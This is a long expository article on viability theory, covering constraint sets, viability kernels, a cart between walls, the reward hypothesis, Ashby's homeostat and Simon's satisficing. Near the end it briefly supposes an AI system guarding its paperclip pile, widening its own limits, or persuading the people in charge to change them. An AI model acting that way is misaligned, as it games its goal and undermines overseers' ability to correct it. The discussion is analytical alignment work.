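# Viability theory and goals defined as staying within limits

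## A goal as a set of conditions to stay within

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how a system can stay inside set limits as it changes. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded it in the late 1970s with living things and economies in mind, and engineers have since applied it to robots and aircraft. In viability theory, the counterpart of a goal is a region. The system does well as long as it stays inside that region, and no place inside it counts as better than any other. Other mathematical accounts of purposeful behaviour usually describe a goal as a state to reach or a quantity to maximise.

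Body temperature is a familiar case. *Aging and Thermoregulatory Control*, a medical review, gives the safe range for the body's core as 35 to 39 °C. Above 40.5 °C, the risk of multiple organ failure climbs quickly, according to *Heat Stress and Kidney Injury*. The body gains heat from its metabolism and loses it through the skin, and the brain adjusts both. In the heat, it widens the skin's blood vessels and starts sweating. In the cold, shivering and physical activity can together raise heat production to as much as 600% above the resting rate, as *Perioperative Hypothermia* reports. The same review finds that core temperature normally stays within a few tenths of a degree, apart from daily and monthly rhythms of about one degree. This is much tighter than safety requires. A healthy body also holds its temperature near 37 °C, which the limits alone don't explain because they give no reason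 to prefer 37 °C to 38 °C.

The *state* of a system is the list of variables that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines how the system evolves. Core temperature alone is not a complete state, because the arms and legs also store heat. Two people with a core temperature of 37 °C can fare differently in a cold room if one of them has already lost heat from their limbs. An *action* is anything the system or its controller can choose, such as sweating or walking into the shade. A *disturbance* is an influence that nobody in the system chooses, such as a change in the weather. A *trajectory* is the course of the state over time. The *constraint set*, K, is the set of states that satisfy every limit. Here, it contains all states with a core temperature between 35 and 39 °C, whatever the temperature of the limbs. A trajectory is *viable* if it never leaves K.

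A hiker who sets out at noon on a hot day may be able to keep their temperature below 39 °C by taking long rests in the shade, or it may stay below 39 °C however they behave. Viability theory distinguishes these two cases. A set of states is *viable* if, from each state in it, at least one choice of actions keeps the system in the set forever. It is *invariant* if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) defines both terms in studying how to keep an epidemic within the capacity of intensive-care units. If the set of epidemic states that hospitals can cope with is viable, a government that starts in the set has at least one admissible policy that keeps the wards from overflowing, and if the set is invariant, every admissible policy does so.

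Invariance can also be defined to cover disturbances, in which case it guarantees that the system stays within its limits whichever of those disturbances occur. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) point out in *Viability Theory* that viability and invariance are equivalent when each starting state has only one possible future, since one trajectory staying inside the limits then means that all of them do.

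Staying inside a set is also different from converging to one. An *attractor* is a set of states that trajectories approach in the long run from a substantial share of starting points. Mathematicians have not settled on a single definition. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, proposed that a randomly chosen starting point should have a positive chance of approaching the set, and that no smaller set should attract practically the same points. A trajectory can meet these conditions and still pass through disastrous states on the way. If a patient's body heated up to 43 °C and then settled at 37 °C, its temperature would have converged, but the patient might well be dead. A temperature that varied between 36 and 38 °C for a lifetime would stay within those limits without ever settling at one value.

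### Several velocities at each state

The usual way to describe change is a differential equation, x′ = f(x), which assigns to each state x one velocity x′, the rate and direction in which the state is changing. If f is reasonably smooth, each starting point has exactly one future, which leaves no room for choice.

Viability theory uses a looser rule, the *differential inclusion* x′ ∈ F(x), which means that the actual velocity x′ is one of the velocities in the set F(x). A system with a controller can be written in this form. If its velocity is f(x, u), where u is the action and U(x) is the set of actions available in state x, then F(x) is the set of velocities f(x, u) for all u in U(x). F(x) contains only the possible velocities, so the actions no longer appear in the notation.

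Suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree an hour when the heater is on and falls by one degree an hour when it is off. Then F(x) contains just two velocities, +1 and −1, at every temperature. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, used this same inclusion, without the heater, to show why the definition of a solution needs care. Only two smooth curves starting from zero obey the rule, one that rises forever and one that falls forever, and both eventually leave any bounded range of temperatures. A thermostat produces a zigzag, with a corner at each switch where the velocity is undefined. Aubin and Cellina therefore admitted absolutely continuous functions, which can have such corners and need to obey the rule only at almost every instant. Under this definition, the thermostat's zigzag counts as a solution.

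Control was only one of their reasons for allowing several velocities. A modeller who can't describe a system fully, or doesn't know how the controls affect it, can still write down a set of velocities that might occur. This is convenient, but it hides who or what picks the velocity. If a controller picks it, one viable trajectory is enough, because the controller can follow it. If F(x) only records the modeller's ignorance, the system may not follow that trajectory, so invariance is the property to look for. By 2011 Aubin and colleagues had separate names for the two cases, using "regulons" for the quantities that regulate a system and "tyches", after the Greek word for chance, for disturbances that no one controls.

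### From Monod's title to a theory

By the account of Aubin and colleagues, the theory began in 1976 as a translation of a book title. The book was *Chance and Necessity* (1970) by the French molecular biologist Jacques Monod, who argued that random mutations supply the novelties of life and that natural selection decides which of them last. Monod took the title from a saying attributed, perhaps wrongly, to the Greek philosopher Democritus, that everything in the universe is the fruit of chance and necessity. Aubin rendered the two words as two conditions:

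x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K.

Chance is the inclusion, which leaves several directions open at each moment t, and necessity is the requirement that the state be in K at every moment. In *Viability Theory*, the monograph that the 2011 book updates, Aubin (1991) wrote that the state must obey these constraints "under 'death penalty'", and listed examples from several fields: homeostasis in biology, scarcity in economics, and ecological constraints in genetics. Earlier, the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon had written about the constancy of the body's internal conditions, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had described survival as keeping certain variables within limits, and the economist Herbert Simon had described people who settle for what is good enough. Aubin contributed a general mathematics for such cases, much of which had to be built from scratch because calculus had few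 tools for functions whose values are sets.

*A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982), a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, set out the programme for non-mathematicians. Aubin began by complaining that economists and social scientists wanted predictive models from mathematics. Prediction makes sense for a system that one can restart at will and whose future surroundings one knows something about, but an economy meets neither condition. Aubin called such systems "macrosystems" and wanted a mathematics that would identify which courses of events are possible for them and rule out some that are not.

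An inclusion usually allows many trajectories, so one needs a way to select among them. The established method was optimal control theory, which selects the trajectory that minimizes an objective function. Aubin objected that this method makes three assumptions: someone operates the controls; that person has information about the future, at least in the form of probabilities, without which the objective function is undefined; and all decisions, even conditional ones, are made once and for all at the start. Aubin and Cellina described the second assumption more sharply, as perfect knowledge of the future, and added that the systems produced by Darwinian evolution seem to have no aims or targets. Such systems need only remain "alive", in the sense of satisfying the constraints that bind them. Selecting by viability means keeping only the trajectories that satisfy the constraints at every instant.

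The objection is strong against a plan computed in advance and carried out without adjustment. It is weaker against optimal control as engineers often practise it, where the solution is a rule that gives an action for every state and so responds to events as they happen. Viability theory also requires some knowledge of the future. To establish that some trajectory remains in K forever, one has to know which velocities will be available in all the states it passes through. But one doesn't need probabilities or a way to weigh one acceptable future against another, which still considerably reduces what one must know about an economy or a species.

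Aubin illustrated the idea with a market. The state is how consumers divide the goods among themselves, K is the set of allocations that the available stock can cover, and prices are the actions. Aubin treated each consumer as an automaton that changes its consumption at a rate depending on the price and on what it already consumes, without maximising anything. According to Aubin's analysis, some course of prices keeps total consumption within supply, provided that no consumer can spend more than they earn. Queues could serve the same purpose as prices.

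The paper also describes how such a system behaves. While the state is in the interior of K, the system can keep the control it inherited from the past. If the state reaches the boundary with an outward velocity, the system is in crisis. Either it must find a control that pushes the state back inside, or the limits must widen. If neither happens, the trajectory "dies". In the 1991 book, Aubin turned the first part of this description into an "inertia principle", by which controls stay constant until viability is at stake, and compared the result to the fossil record, in which long periods of stability alternate with short bursts of change. Aubin offered this as a metaphor and acknowledged that the theory was still too young to be "applied" in the engineering sense.

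A lorry one metre from a wall and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has not yet broken any limit, but braking can no longer keep it from hitting the wall. Being within the limits is therefore enough only in a region that contains no such states. The central problem of viability theory is to find the part of K, the set of permitted states, from which at least one choice of actions keeps the system in K forever. This part is called the viability kernel.

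This is why Aubin and colleagues use what they call the "inverse approach". In the direct approach, one picks a starting state and gathers as many facts as possible about what follows. Much of that information may be useless, and it may not hold for a slightly different starting state. In the inverse approach, one chooses a desired property and then looks for the starting states that allow it. One also distinguishes states from which at least one trajectory has the property from states from which all of them do. For the hiker, the direct approach is to simulate an afternoon's walk and read off the temperature. The inverse approach is to ask how warm, and how far from shelter, a person can be at noon and still have a safe way home.

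The mathematics of viability theory is the same wherever K comes from. Starvation or bankruptcy may impose it, or a designer may specify it. Aubin and colleagues allow for both, distinguishing systems that people only observe, such as economies, from systems they build, such as robots. In a system that people build, it is natural to call K the goal, although this is a somewhat odd use of the theory, since Aubin devised it partly to avoid attributing goals to anything.

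### A cart between two walls

A cart on a straight track shows these ideas in a very small setting. There is a wall at −1 and another at 1, and the cart must never hit either of them. Its position is p and its speed is v, which is positive when the cart moves to the right and negative when it moves to the left. The controller chooses the acceleration u, which can take any value between −1 and 1. There are no disturbances, so the whole system is

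p′ = v, v′ = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The state is the pair (p, v) because the cart's future depends on its speed as well as its position. The constraint set K consists of all pairs with −1 ≤ p ≤ 1 and places no limit on speed. Written as an inclusion, the dynamics are given by F(p, v), the set of pairs (v, u) with u between −1 and 1. The controller can directly change only the speed, which determines how fast the position changes. The cart may come to rest touching a wall, but reaching the wall with any speed left counts as hitting it.

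If the cart starts at rest at the midpoint, a controller that leaves u at 0 keeps it safe forever, but a controller that holds u at 1 drives it into the right-hand wall after √2 (about 1.41) units of time. K is therefore not invariant.

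## Choosing between limits to keep, a state to reach and a quantity to maximise

Someone setting a goal for the cart could require it to stay off the walls, come to rest at the midpoint, or cover as much ground as it can in an hour. If the cart is at rest near the right-hand wall, it already meets the first goal and can stay where it is. To meet the second, it has to make one short journey, and to meet the third, it has to keep moving for the whole hour.

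### Staying in and coming back

A marble on a flat tray with a rim stays on the tray unless someone flicks it hard enough to jump the rim. After a gentle push, friction stops it in a new place. A marble in a bowl also stays in after a gentle push, but it rolls back to the bottom. In both cases, the states in which the marble is inside the rim and too slow to get over it form an invariant set. The bowl also has an attractor, its lowest point.

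In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition applies to a whole physical system, without dividing it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly reducing the error. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next step begins to correct the change and the program still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or print something wrong after such interference. A ball in a valley also qualifies. It qualifies more strongly when the system includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball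 to the bottom, because the robot can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it. A satellite does not qualify, because after a nudge it continues in a new orbit.

Flint also discusses a bottle cap, a test case from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny part of the space they could occupy, so some definitions of optimisation would wrongly count it as an optimiser. Flint's definition excludes it because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the target set, with all the molecules inside, is no smaller than the basin.

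A system that only keeps limits fails the test for the same reason. Suppose a controller keeps the cart between the walls from every state where that is possible, and does nothing more. Its trajectories start in a set and stay there without converging on a smaller one. It is reasonable to exclude a bottle cap on these grounds, but odd to exclude a pilot who holds an aircraft within its limits through a storm, since the pilot is plainly acting with a purpose. Flint's definition covers the pilot only if the aircraft also tends towards some smaller region, or would return after leaving its limits.

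The verdict changes if the system can return to its limits after leaving them. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house between 18 and 22 °C. If someone leaves the windows open and the house cools to 10 °C, the heater brings it back into the band once the windows are shut. The basin now includes 10 °C and every other temperature from which the heater can recover, and the band is a smaller set within it. The house therefore qualifies, provided that the band is small enough relative to the basin, though Flint gives no threshold. Requiring a system to stay in K does not ensure that it can return from outside K. Aubin (2018) notes in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, lecture notes from a 1999 course, that whether a set is viable depends only on the velocities inside it. A designer who wants the system to recover from outside K must also make K a target.

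An optimising system also has limits to stay within, because it stops tending towards its target if a push takes it out of its basin. Flint says that the system then "dies", and Aubin uses the same word for a trajectory that leaves K.

The weak point in the definition is the choice of target. Flint says a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. But if a configuration includes the balls' speeds, the configurations in which every ball is at rest also form a small set, and the table reaches that set after any nudge. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on such definitions, raises the worry that one can always call a system's actual outcome its target. It also observes that definitions based on attractors count very simple systems as optimising, though most people use the word for something unusual or impressive. Whether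 a system counts as keeping limits or as pursuing a target therefore depends partly on which set of states one watches.

### Rewriting one kind of goal as another

One can turn limits into an objective to minimise by giving a trajectory a penalty of zero if it stays inside K and infinity if it ever leaves. The lowest penalty achievable from a state is then zero exactly when the state belongs to the viability kernel.

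Another way is to maximise the time until the system leaves K. If the cart sets off from the midpoint towards the right-hand wall at speed 2, full braking delays the crash as long as possible, to about 0.59 units of time. A cart at rest at the midpoint can stay off the walls forever. If K is closed and the velocities are continuous and do not grow too fast with the state, the viability kernel consists of the states whose longest possible stay is infinite. Aubin shows that, under these conditions, a state that allows stays of every finite length also allows an endless one. The maximum exit time also ranks the states outside the kernel, which the kernel alone does not do. If K is closed and bounded and every trajectory eventually leaves it, some states allow the longest stay of all, and Aubin calls the set of these states the "viability core".

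Infinite penalties are hard to compute with, so *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) penalises the worst violation along the trajectory instead. For the cart, one could take g = |p| − 1, where p is its position, so that g is negative between the walls and positive beyond them. The controller tries to minimise the largest value of g along the trajectory, and the starting state is safe if that minimum is zero or below. The minimum varies continuously with the starting state. In the paper's setting, it is also the only continuous solution, in a generalised sense, of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which relates the minimum for each state to the minimums for neighbouring states.

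The worst violation, g, is safe to use as a test but slightly misleading as a goal. A cart that leaves the midpoint at speed 1 can brake fully and stop at 0.5, or brake at half strength and stop just as it touches the wall. Both options stay within the limits, but a controller that minimised g would always brake fully, because that leaves more clearance. For the goal to match the limits, every value of g at or below zero has to count as equally good.

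Conversely, an objective can be turned into limits by adding a variable to the state. Suppose the cart must stay off the walls while using as little fuel as possible. It burns fuel at the rate |u|, where u is its acceleration. Let y be the fuel left in the tank, so that y′ = −|u|, and add the limit y ≥ 0. From the midpoint at speed 1, the cart needs one unit of fuel to stop. If it starts with y = 1, it can stop safely with an empty tank. If it starts with y = 0.9, it runs out of fuel while still moving at a speed of at least 0.1, and drifts into the wall. The smallest starting y from which the cart can stay within all its limits is therefore the least fuel it needs.

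The general version replaces fuel with any running cost l(x, u) that is never negative:

x′ = f(x, u), y′ = −l(x, u), y ≥ 0.

Let V(x) be the lowest total cost from state x. If some choice of actions achieves it, the system can keep the limits from the pair (x, y) exactly when y is at least V(x). The viability kernel of the enlarged problem is therefore the *epigraph* of V, the set of points on or above its graph. Aubin proves a version of this that also covers discounted costs, and credits the mathematician Hélène Frankowska with the strategy. The same method works for reaching a target state. If each unit of time before arrival adds one unit of cost, the lowest cost is the shortest time to get there. *A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (2012) extends the construction to several costs. The kernel then contains the combinations of budgets that suffice from each state, and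 its lower edge gives the trade-offs in which no cost can be reduced without raising another.

One can rewrite either kind of goal as the other, so they differ mainly in how the system selects its actions and how many it can select from. A cart with exactly one unit of fuel can choose how hard to brake, but it can never speed up. With three units, it could stop, travel back to the left at speed 1 and stop again. A cart that minimises fuel use would use one unit in both cases, while a cart that only has to keep y above zero may use all three. Minimising a quantity is thus like setting the tightest limit on it that the system can meet, and loosening that limit allows more actions.

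Something else then has to choose among the actions that stay within the limits. Aubin and colleagues propose selection rules that they call myopic, opportunistic, conservative or lazy, which use knowledge of the present and sometimes the past instead of forecasts. Setting limits suits a designer who knows which outcomes would be unacceptable but not how many units of fuel a centimetre of clearance is worth. This approach is less useful when the remaining options differ in ways that matter, because the limits don't favour the good ones.

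### A limit on the chance of failure

Limits are harder to translate into an objective when outcomes depend on chance. If every available action carries some risk of leaving K, an infinite penalty for leaving gives them all an infinite expected penalty, so a one-in-a-million risk counts the same as near-certain failure. Ranking actions by their probability of staying in K avoids this problem and is still an ordinary objective, with a value of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. A fixed limit on that probability, however, is a constraint rather than a quantity to maximise.

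Suppose a designer accepts at most a 5% chance of failure and, among the options within that limit, prefers more output to less. The designer can choose one of three options or toss a fair coin to decide between two of them.

| Option | Output | Chance of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8% | No |
| B | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 5 | 4% | Yes |
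| Half B, half C | 2.5 | 2% | Yes |

B ranks above A because A breaks the limit. But a coin toss between A and C ranks above a coin toss between B and C, because both tosses are within the limit and the first has twice the output. Mixing A and B with the same alternative, C, has therefore reversed their order.

This breaks the *independence axiom*, one of four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on rational preferences. Together, the conditions guarantee that a person's choices maximise the expected value of some number, called utility. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that yields an apple on heads to one that yields a banana on heads, if both yield chocolate on tails. No utility can reproduce the designer's ranking. The designer prefers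 B to A, so u(B) would have to be greater than u(A). Then ½u(B) + ½u(C) would be greater than ½u(A) + ½u(C), but the designer ranks the two mixtures the other way round.

A second axiom, continuity, also fails. It requires that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. For example, three options might have outputs of 10, 5 and 0 and failure chances of 5%, 5% and 8%. The first is better than the second, but mixing in any chance of the third raises the risk of failure above 5% and makes the mixture worse than the second, so no mixture is exactly as good as the second.

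Replacing the limit with a penalty for risk does not single out the designer's best plan, which is a lottery that picks A five times in eight and C otherwise, for an output of 6.25 at a risk of exactly 5%. No penalty makes this lottery score higher than all the individual options, because a lottery's score is the average of the scores of its parts. For example, the penalty could subtract a fixed amount of output for each percentage point of risk. In the table, A and B both yield 1.25 units of output per point of risk, so a penalty below 1.25 makes A the best option, which breaks the limit, and a penalty above 1.25 makes C the best option, which produces nothing. At exactly 1.25, all the options tie, so the penalty gives no reason to respect the limit.

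The example matters for the *reward hypothesis*, a guiding idea in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that, on their reading of it, the hypothesis holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step if and only if preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about how delay affects them. They also give their own example of a constrained goal that breaks the independence axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) counted the hypothesis among three assumptions the field should re-examine. They asked researchers to know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, not to abandon the hypothesis, and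 listed constraints among the alternatives. David Abel is an author of both papers.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that no single reward, maximised in expectation, can represent an animal's goal. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and other needs into one drive whose reduction serves as the reward. But they argue that temperature, acidity and similar variables have lethal limits, so an animal has to meet a minimum standard for each need and gains little from maximising it. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget", which has the same structure as the designer's 5%. The best policy for such a goal may be to decide at random whether to forage, doing so half the time. By contrast, maximising a single reward never requires randomness,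 because some policy without it always does at least as well.

The mathematics is sound, but Hamidi and Deacon don't give enough support for the step from lethal limits to a survival budget. A lethal limit applies to the state of the body. An animal that maximised its chance of staying alive would respect that limit and satisfy every axiom. Independence fails only if the animal also treats some level of risk as a fixed ceiling, accepting a 4.9% risk for a little food but refusing a 5.1% risk for a great deal. Hamidi and Deacon offer no evidence that animals do this. They cite experiments in which artificial agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one reward in changing environments. Those experiments compare how well the designs learn, and a design can learn badly even from a reward that describes its goal perfectly.

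They also argue that completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared, fails. Evolution fills different niches with organisms that no single scale can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. This is a weaker challenge, because the axiom concerns the preferences of one agent, and evolution is not an agent choosing between grass and grasshoppers.

Defenders of a single reward have several replies. Bowling and colleagues take the axioms to describe rational goals, so they don't count a constrained objective that breaks independence as a goal. This protects the hypothesis by narrowing it, which fits their stated aim of finding the conditions under which it holds. A defender can also object that the designer in the coin example would choose a plan and then, using the same ranking, abandon it halfway through. If the coin lands heads, the machine is about to run A at a risk of 8%, and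 a designer who applied the 5% limit afresh would stop it and run B. The limit also looks doubtful as a statement of what anyone wants, because it rules out going from 5% to 5.001% for any gain in output, however large.

Some other counterexamples to the reward hypothesis can be resolved by giving the agent more memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proved that such a reward cannot express the standard formulas for risk aversion either, under which an agent might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This agent still maximises the expected value of a curved function of its total payoff. If it keeps the running total in its state, as the cart keeps track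 of its fuel, each reward can be the change in that function. No amount of memory helps with the 5% limit, because the argument from independence rules out every utility, including one that depends on the whole history.

The importance of the example depends on what the 5% refers to. If the designer runs a thousand machines and can tolerate fifty failures, running A on half of them and leaving the rest idle is a sensible plan, with forty expected failures. An individual machine's 8% risk is then no reason to stop it. If there is a single machine and a person's life depends on it, the objection about changing course after the coin toss is much harder to dismiss. A designer who still wants to limit the risk of the whole plan can add the remaining risk allowance to the state. The allowance is 5% before the toss. The plan can set it to 8% after heads and zero after tails, an average of 4%, so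 a machine that gets heads is allowed to run A.

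## Writing down the variables and their limits

To state a goal as limits, you have to decide which variables matter and how far each may go. Physiologists worked on this problem long before viability theory existed. In the 1920s Walter Cannon, building on Claude Bernard's work, coined the word *homeostasis* for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady enough to go on working. Textbooks now usually define it more narrowly, as a feedback mechanism that compares a variable with a target value, the *set point*, and pushes the variable back towards it. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) traces the narrow version to the cyberneticists, who studied control in machines and animals in the 1940s.

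Limits alone do not explain why body temperature stays near 37 °C. A set point would, but some physiologists doubt that the body contains one. Romanovsky, whose work Bechtel and Bich discuss, argues that the brain region once thought to act as the thermostat does not compare the current temperature with a stored value. On this view, several independent mechanisms each raise or lower the temperature, and it settles where they balance. Limits are easier to establish because an observer can find them from outside, by seeing what happens when a variable crosses them.

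### Ashby's essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gave the name *essential variables* to those closely tied to an animal's survival and to one another. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 mm of mercury to 30 soon kills him. To find a species' essential variables, one starts its members from many different states and observes in which variables a large change grows and spreads instead of soon fading. Once a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. Ashby admitted that the boundary between essential and other variables is blurred and asked only for a rough order of importance. By this definition, an animal survives if its trajectory keeps every essential variable within its limits, which viability theory calls a viable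 trajectory.

Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. A kitten may walk into a fire, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and retreats when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a moderate temperature. To explain how the kitten could come to behave like the cat, Ashby proposed a second feedback in addition to the one in which the animal and its surroundings act on each other. When a variable passes a critical value, the animal's own settings change, and they keep changing until the variable stays in range. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. Di Paolo (2006) points out in lecture slides that the system has adapted only if it then finds a new equilibrium, which the second feedback does not guarantee.

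Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test the idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose deflection sent a current to the other three. A stepping switch on each unit set the strength and direction of the incoming currents, using values from a table of random numbers. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung more than about 45° from the centre, its switch began moving to new positions. In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the unit amplified every deflection. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

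An ordinary autopilot wired to the ailerons the wrong way round would roll the aircraft further and further. Ashby argued that an autopilot built like the homeostat would keep changing its settings until the wings were level. The homeostat's magnets can swing past 45° without damage, but an aircraft may crash before its autopilot finds a setting that works. Blind trial and error is safe only if it starts well before the variable reaches a fatal value. In Ashby's account of how ultrastability could evolve, the settings do change before any essential variable leaves its limits.

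### Simon's "good enough"

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon asked how people choose when they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. He proposed replacing a full scale of payoffs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might set a lower limit of $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon defended treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse one before seeing the next. The best acceptance price for each day equals what the seller could expect to get by waiting and setting later prices optimally, but calculating it requires the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without them can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come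 in.

When a choice has several aspects, such as the salary and climate of a job, each aspect i has a threshold kᵢ. An option is satisfactory if its payoff Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every i, so the chooser doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The thresholds, which Simon called *aspiration levels*, rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. A persistent searcher looks for more options before lowering the thresholds.

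Simon called this behaviour *satisficing* in a 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he describes the paper as a model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive.

### Three translations

Satisficing, homeostasis and a task with a definite end all involve a notion of "enough", but they give different constraint sets.

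| Informal goal | Example | Constraint set | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Accept any job that pays enough in a mild enough climate | One-sided thresholds: Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i | The search, and the movement of the thresholds |
| Homeostasis | Keep a room between 18 and 22 °C | Two-sided bands: aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i | The pull towards the middle, and recovery from outside |
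| Bounded task | Make 100 paperclips by Friday | At most 100 clips ever made, and exactly 100 from Friday on | The idea of being finished |

Simon's seller makes one choice and stops, but a constraint has to hold at every moment. As a constraint, "have at least $15,000" would forbid the seller from spending the money after the sale. The aspiration level is also hard to write as a constraint because it moves. One can add it to the state, with a rule for how it rises and falls. But it falls when good options are hard to find, so a system could meet its threshold by searching badly. Setting a fixed minimum limits how far the level can fall.

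A band represents homeostasis better than a threshold does, because too much of a variable does harm as well as too little, and a band limits both. But it leaves out the tendency to return to the middle. A heater that only had to keep the room within the band could leave it at 18.1 °C all winter.

The bounded task is the hardest to translate. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay on AI safety, treats it as a kind of homeostasis, in which an AI asked for 100 paperclips has a set point of 100 and stops once it is close. But a set point applies for as long as the system runs. If someone takes ten clips from the pile, the system has to make ten more, which gives it a reason to guard the pile. Someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants them made and does not need the number maintained. The version in the table avoids this problem by counting the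 clips ever made, which theft cannot reduce. It still sets no limits on anything else the system does after Friday, so a designer who wants the system to switch off has to specify that.

Some needs also return after they are met. The essay's example is novelty, which a person can have enough of today and want again tomorrow. A goal like this is bounded at any one time but requires effort indefinitely.

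### Setting a limit

A limit can be hard, so that K excludes every state beyond it, or soft, so that crossing it is penalised but allowed. The essay on homeostasis proposes a soft version that penalises each variable by the square of its distance from a set point and adds up the weighted penalties. It argues that squaring makes large violations behave increasingly like breaches of a hard limit. This is only roughly true. Suppose two variables have set points of 0, equal weights and limits of 3.5 in either direction. If both are at 3, within their limits, the penalty is 9 + 9 = 18. If one is at 0 and the other at 4, the penalty is only 16, although one limit is broken. With fourth powers, the first case has the lower penalty, 162 against 256, but two variables at 3.4 would still have a higher penalty than the pair at 0 and 4. A designer who wants both limits kept can make them hard and use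 the penalty only to choose among the states inside them. However, hard limits offer no guidance once every available action breaks one.

Limits may also change over time. Body temperature follows a daily rhythm, and Bechtel and Bich describe how the body defends a higher temperature during a fever and a lower one during hibernation. If limits follow a timetable, adding a clock to the state turns them into a fixed constraint set. For a fever, the state also has to include the infection. A system has to prepare for changes in its limits. Suppose a room must be at least 16 °C overnight and at least 20 °C from 8 a.m., and the heater warms it by one degree an hour. If the room is at 16 °C at 5 a.m., it is within the limits but can reach only 19 °C by 8 a.m. The circadian biologist Moore-Ede used the term "predictive homeostasis" for corrections that the body starts before a change arrives. The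 body starts them early because some, such as making new proteins, take a long time.

A safety margin leaves time for a correction to work. According to Ashby, the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it falls below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The response therefore begins before glucose reaches the lower limit. If a variable can approach its limit at a rate r, a correction takes a time τ to halt it, and the measurement may be wrong by e, the correction has to start while the measured value is still at least rτ + e from the limit. Wider margins shrink the range in which no correction is needed. In a band from 18 to 22 °C with a margin of 2 °C at each end, only 20 °C needs no correction.

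Whoever can move the limits can change the goal. If the critical values in an ultrastable machine move from 0 and 5 to 15 and 20, the machine will search for settings that hold the variable in the new range, with no other change to its design. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes that an AI system should let people change its targets, without resisting the changes or causing them itself, but says the details still need to be worked out and tested. A system whose actions can affect a limit may widen it instead of keeping the variable within it. Denying the system direct access to the limits helps, but it can still affect them if it can persuade the people in charge.

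### Limits that go wrong

Leaving a variable out of the state makes the system unpredictable. The omission shows up when the same recorded state leads to different futures on different occasions. For example, after someone drinks a glucose solution, a blood-glucose reading of 120 mg per 100 ml does not show whether the level will rise or fall next. Ashby solved this by adding the rate of change as a second variable.

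When a variable is in the state but has no limit, the omission is harder to notice, because predictions come true and every limit holds even as that variable reaches harmful values. A faulty gas heater can keep a room at exactly 20 °C while filling it with carbon monoxide. Ashby's search for essential variables would not always help, since it finds those that matter to the system's own survival, and a designer also has to include variables that matter to other people. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, found no easy answer, and applied his definition of adaptation mainly to simpler animals.

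A limit can also apply to a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. To show how a machine's goal can change, Ashby described a machine that keeps an internal signal between 0 and 10. A sensor converts an outside quantity a into the signal 5a − 20, so the machine holds a between 4 and 6. If the conversion changes to 5a + 5, the machine holds a between −1 and 1. The signal stays between 0 and 10 in both cases, so the machine's own records look normal, and detecting the error takes a separate measurement of a.

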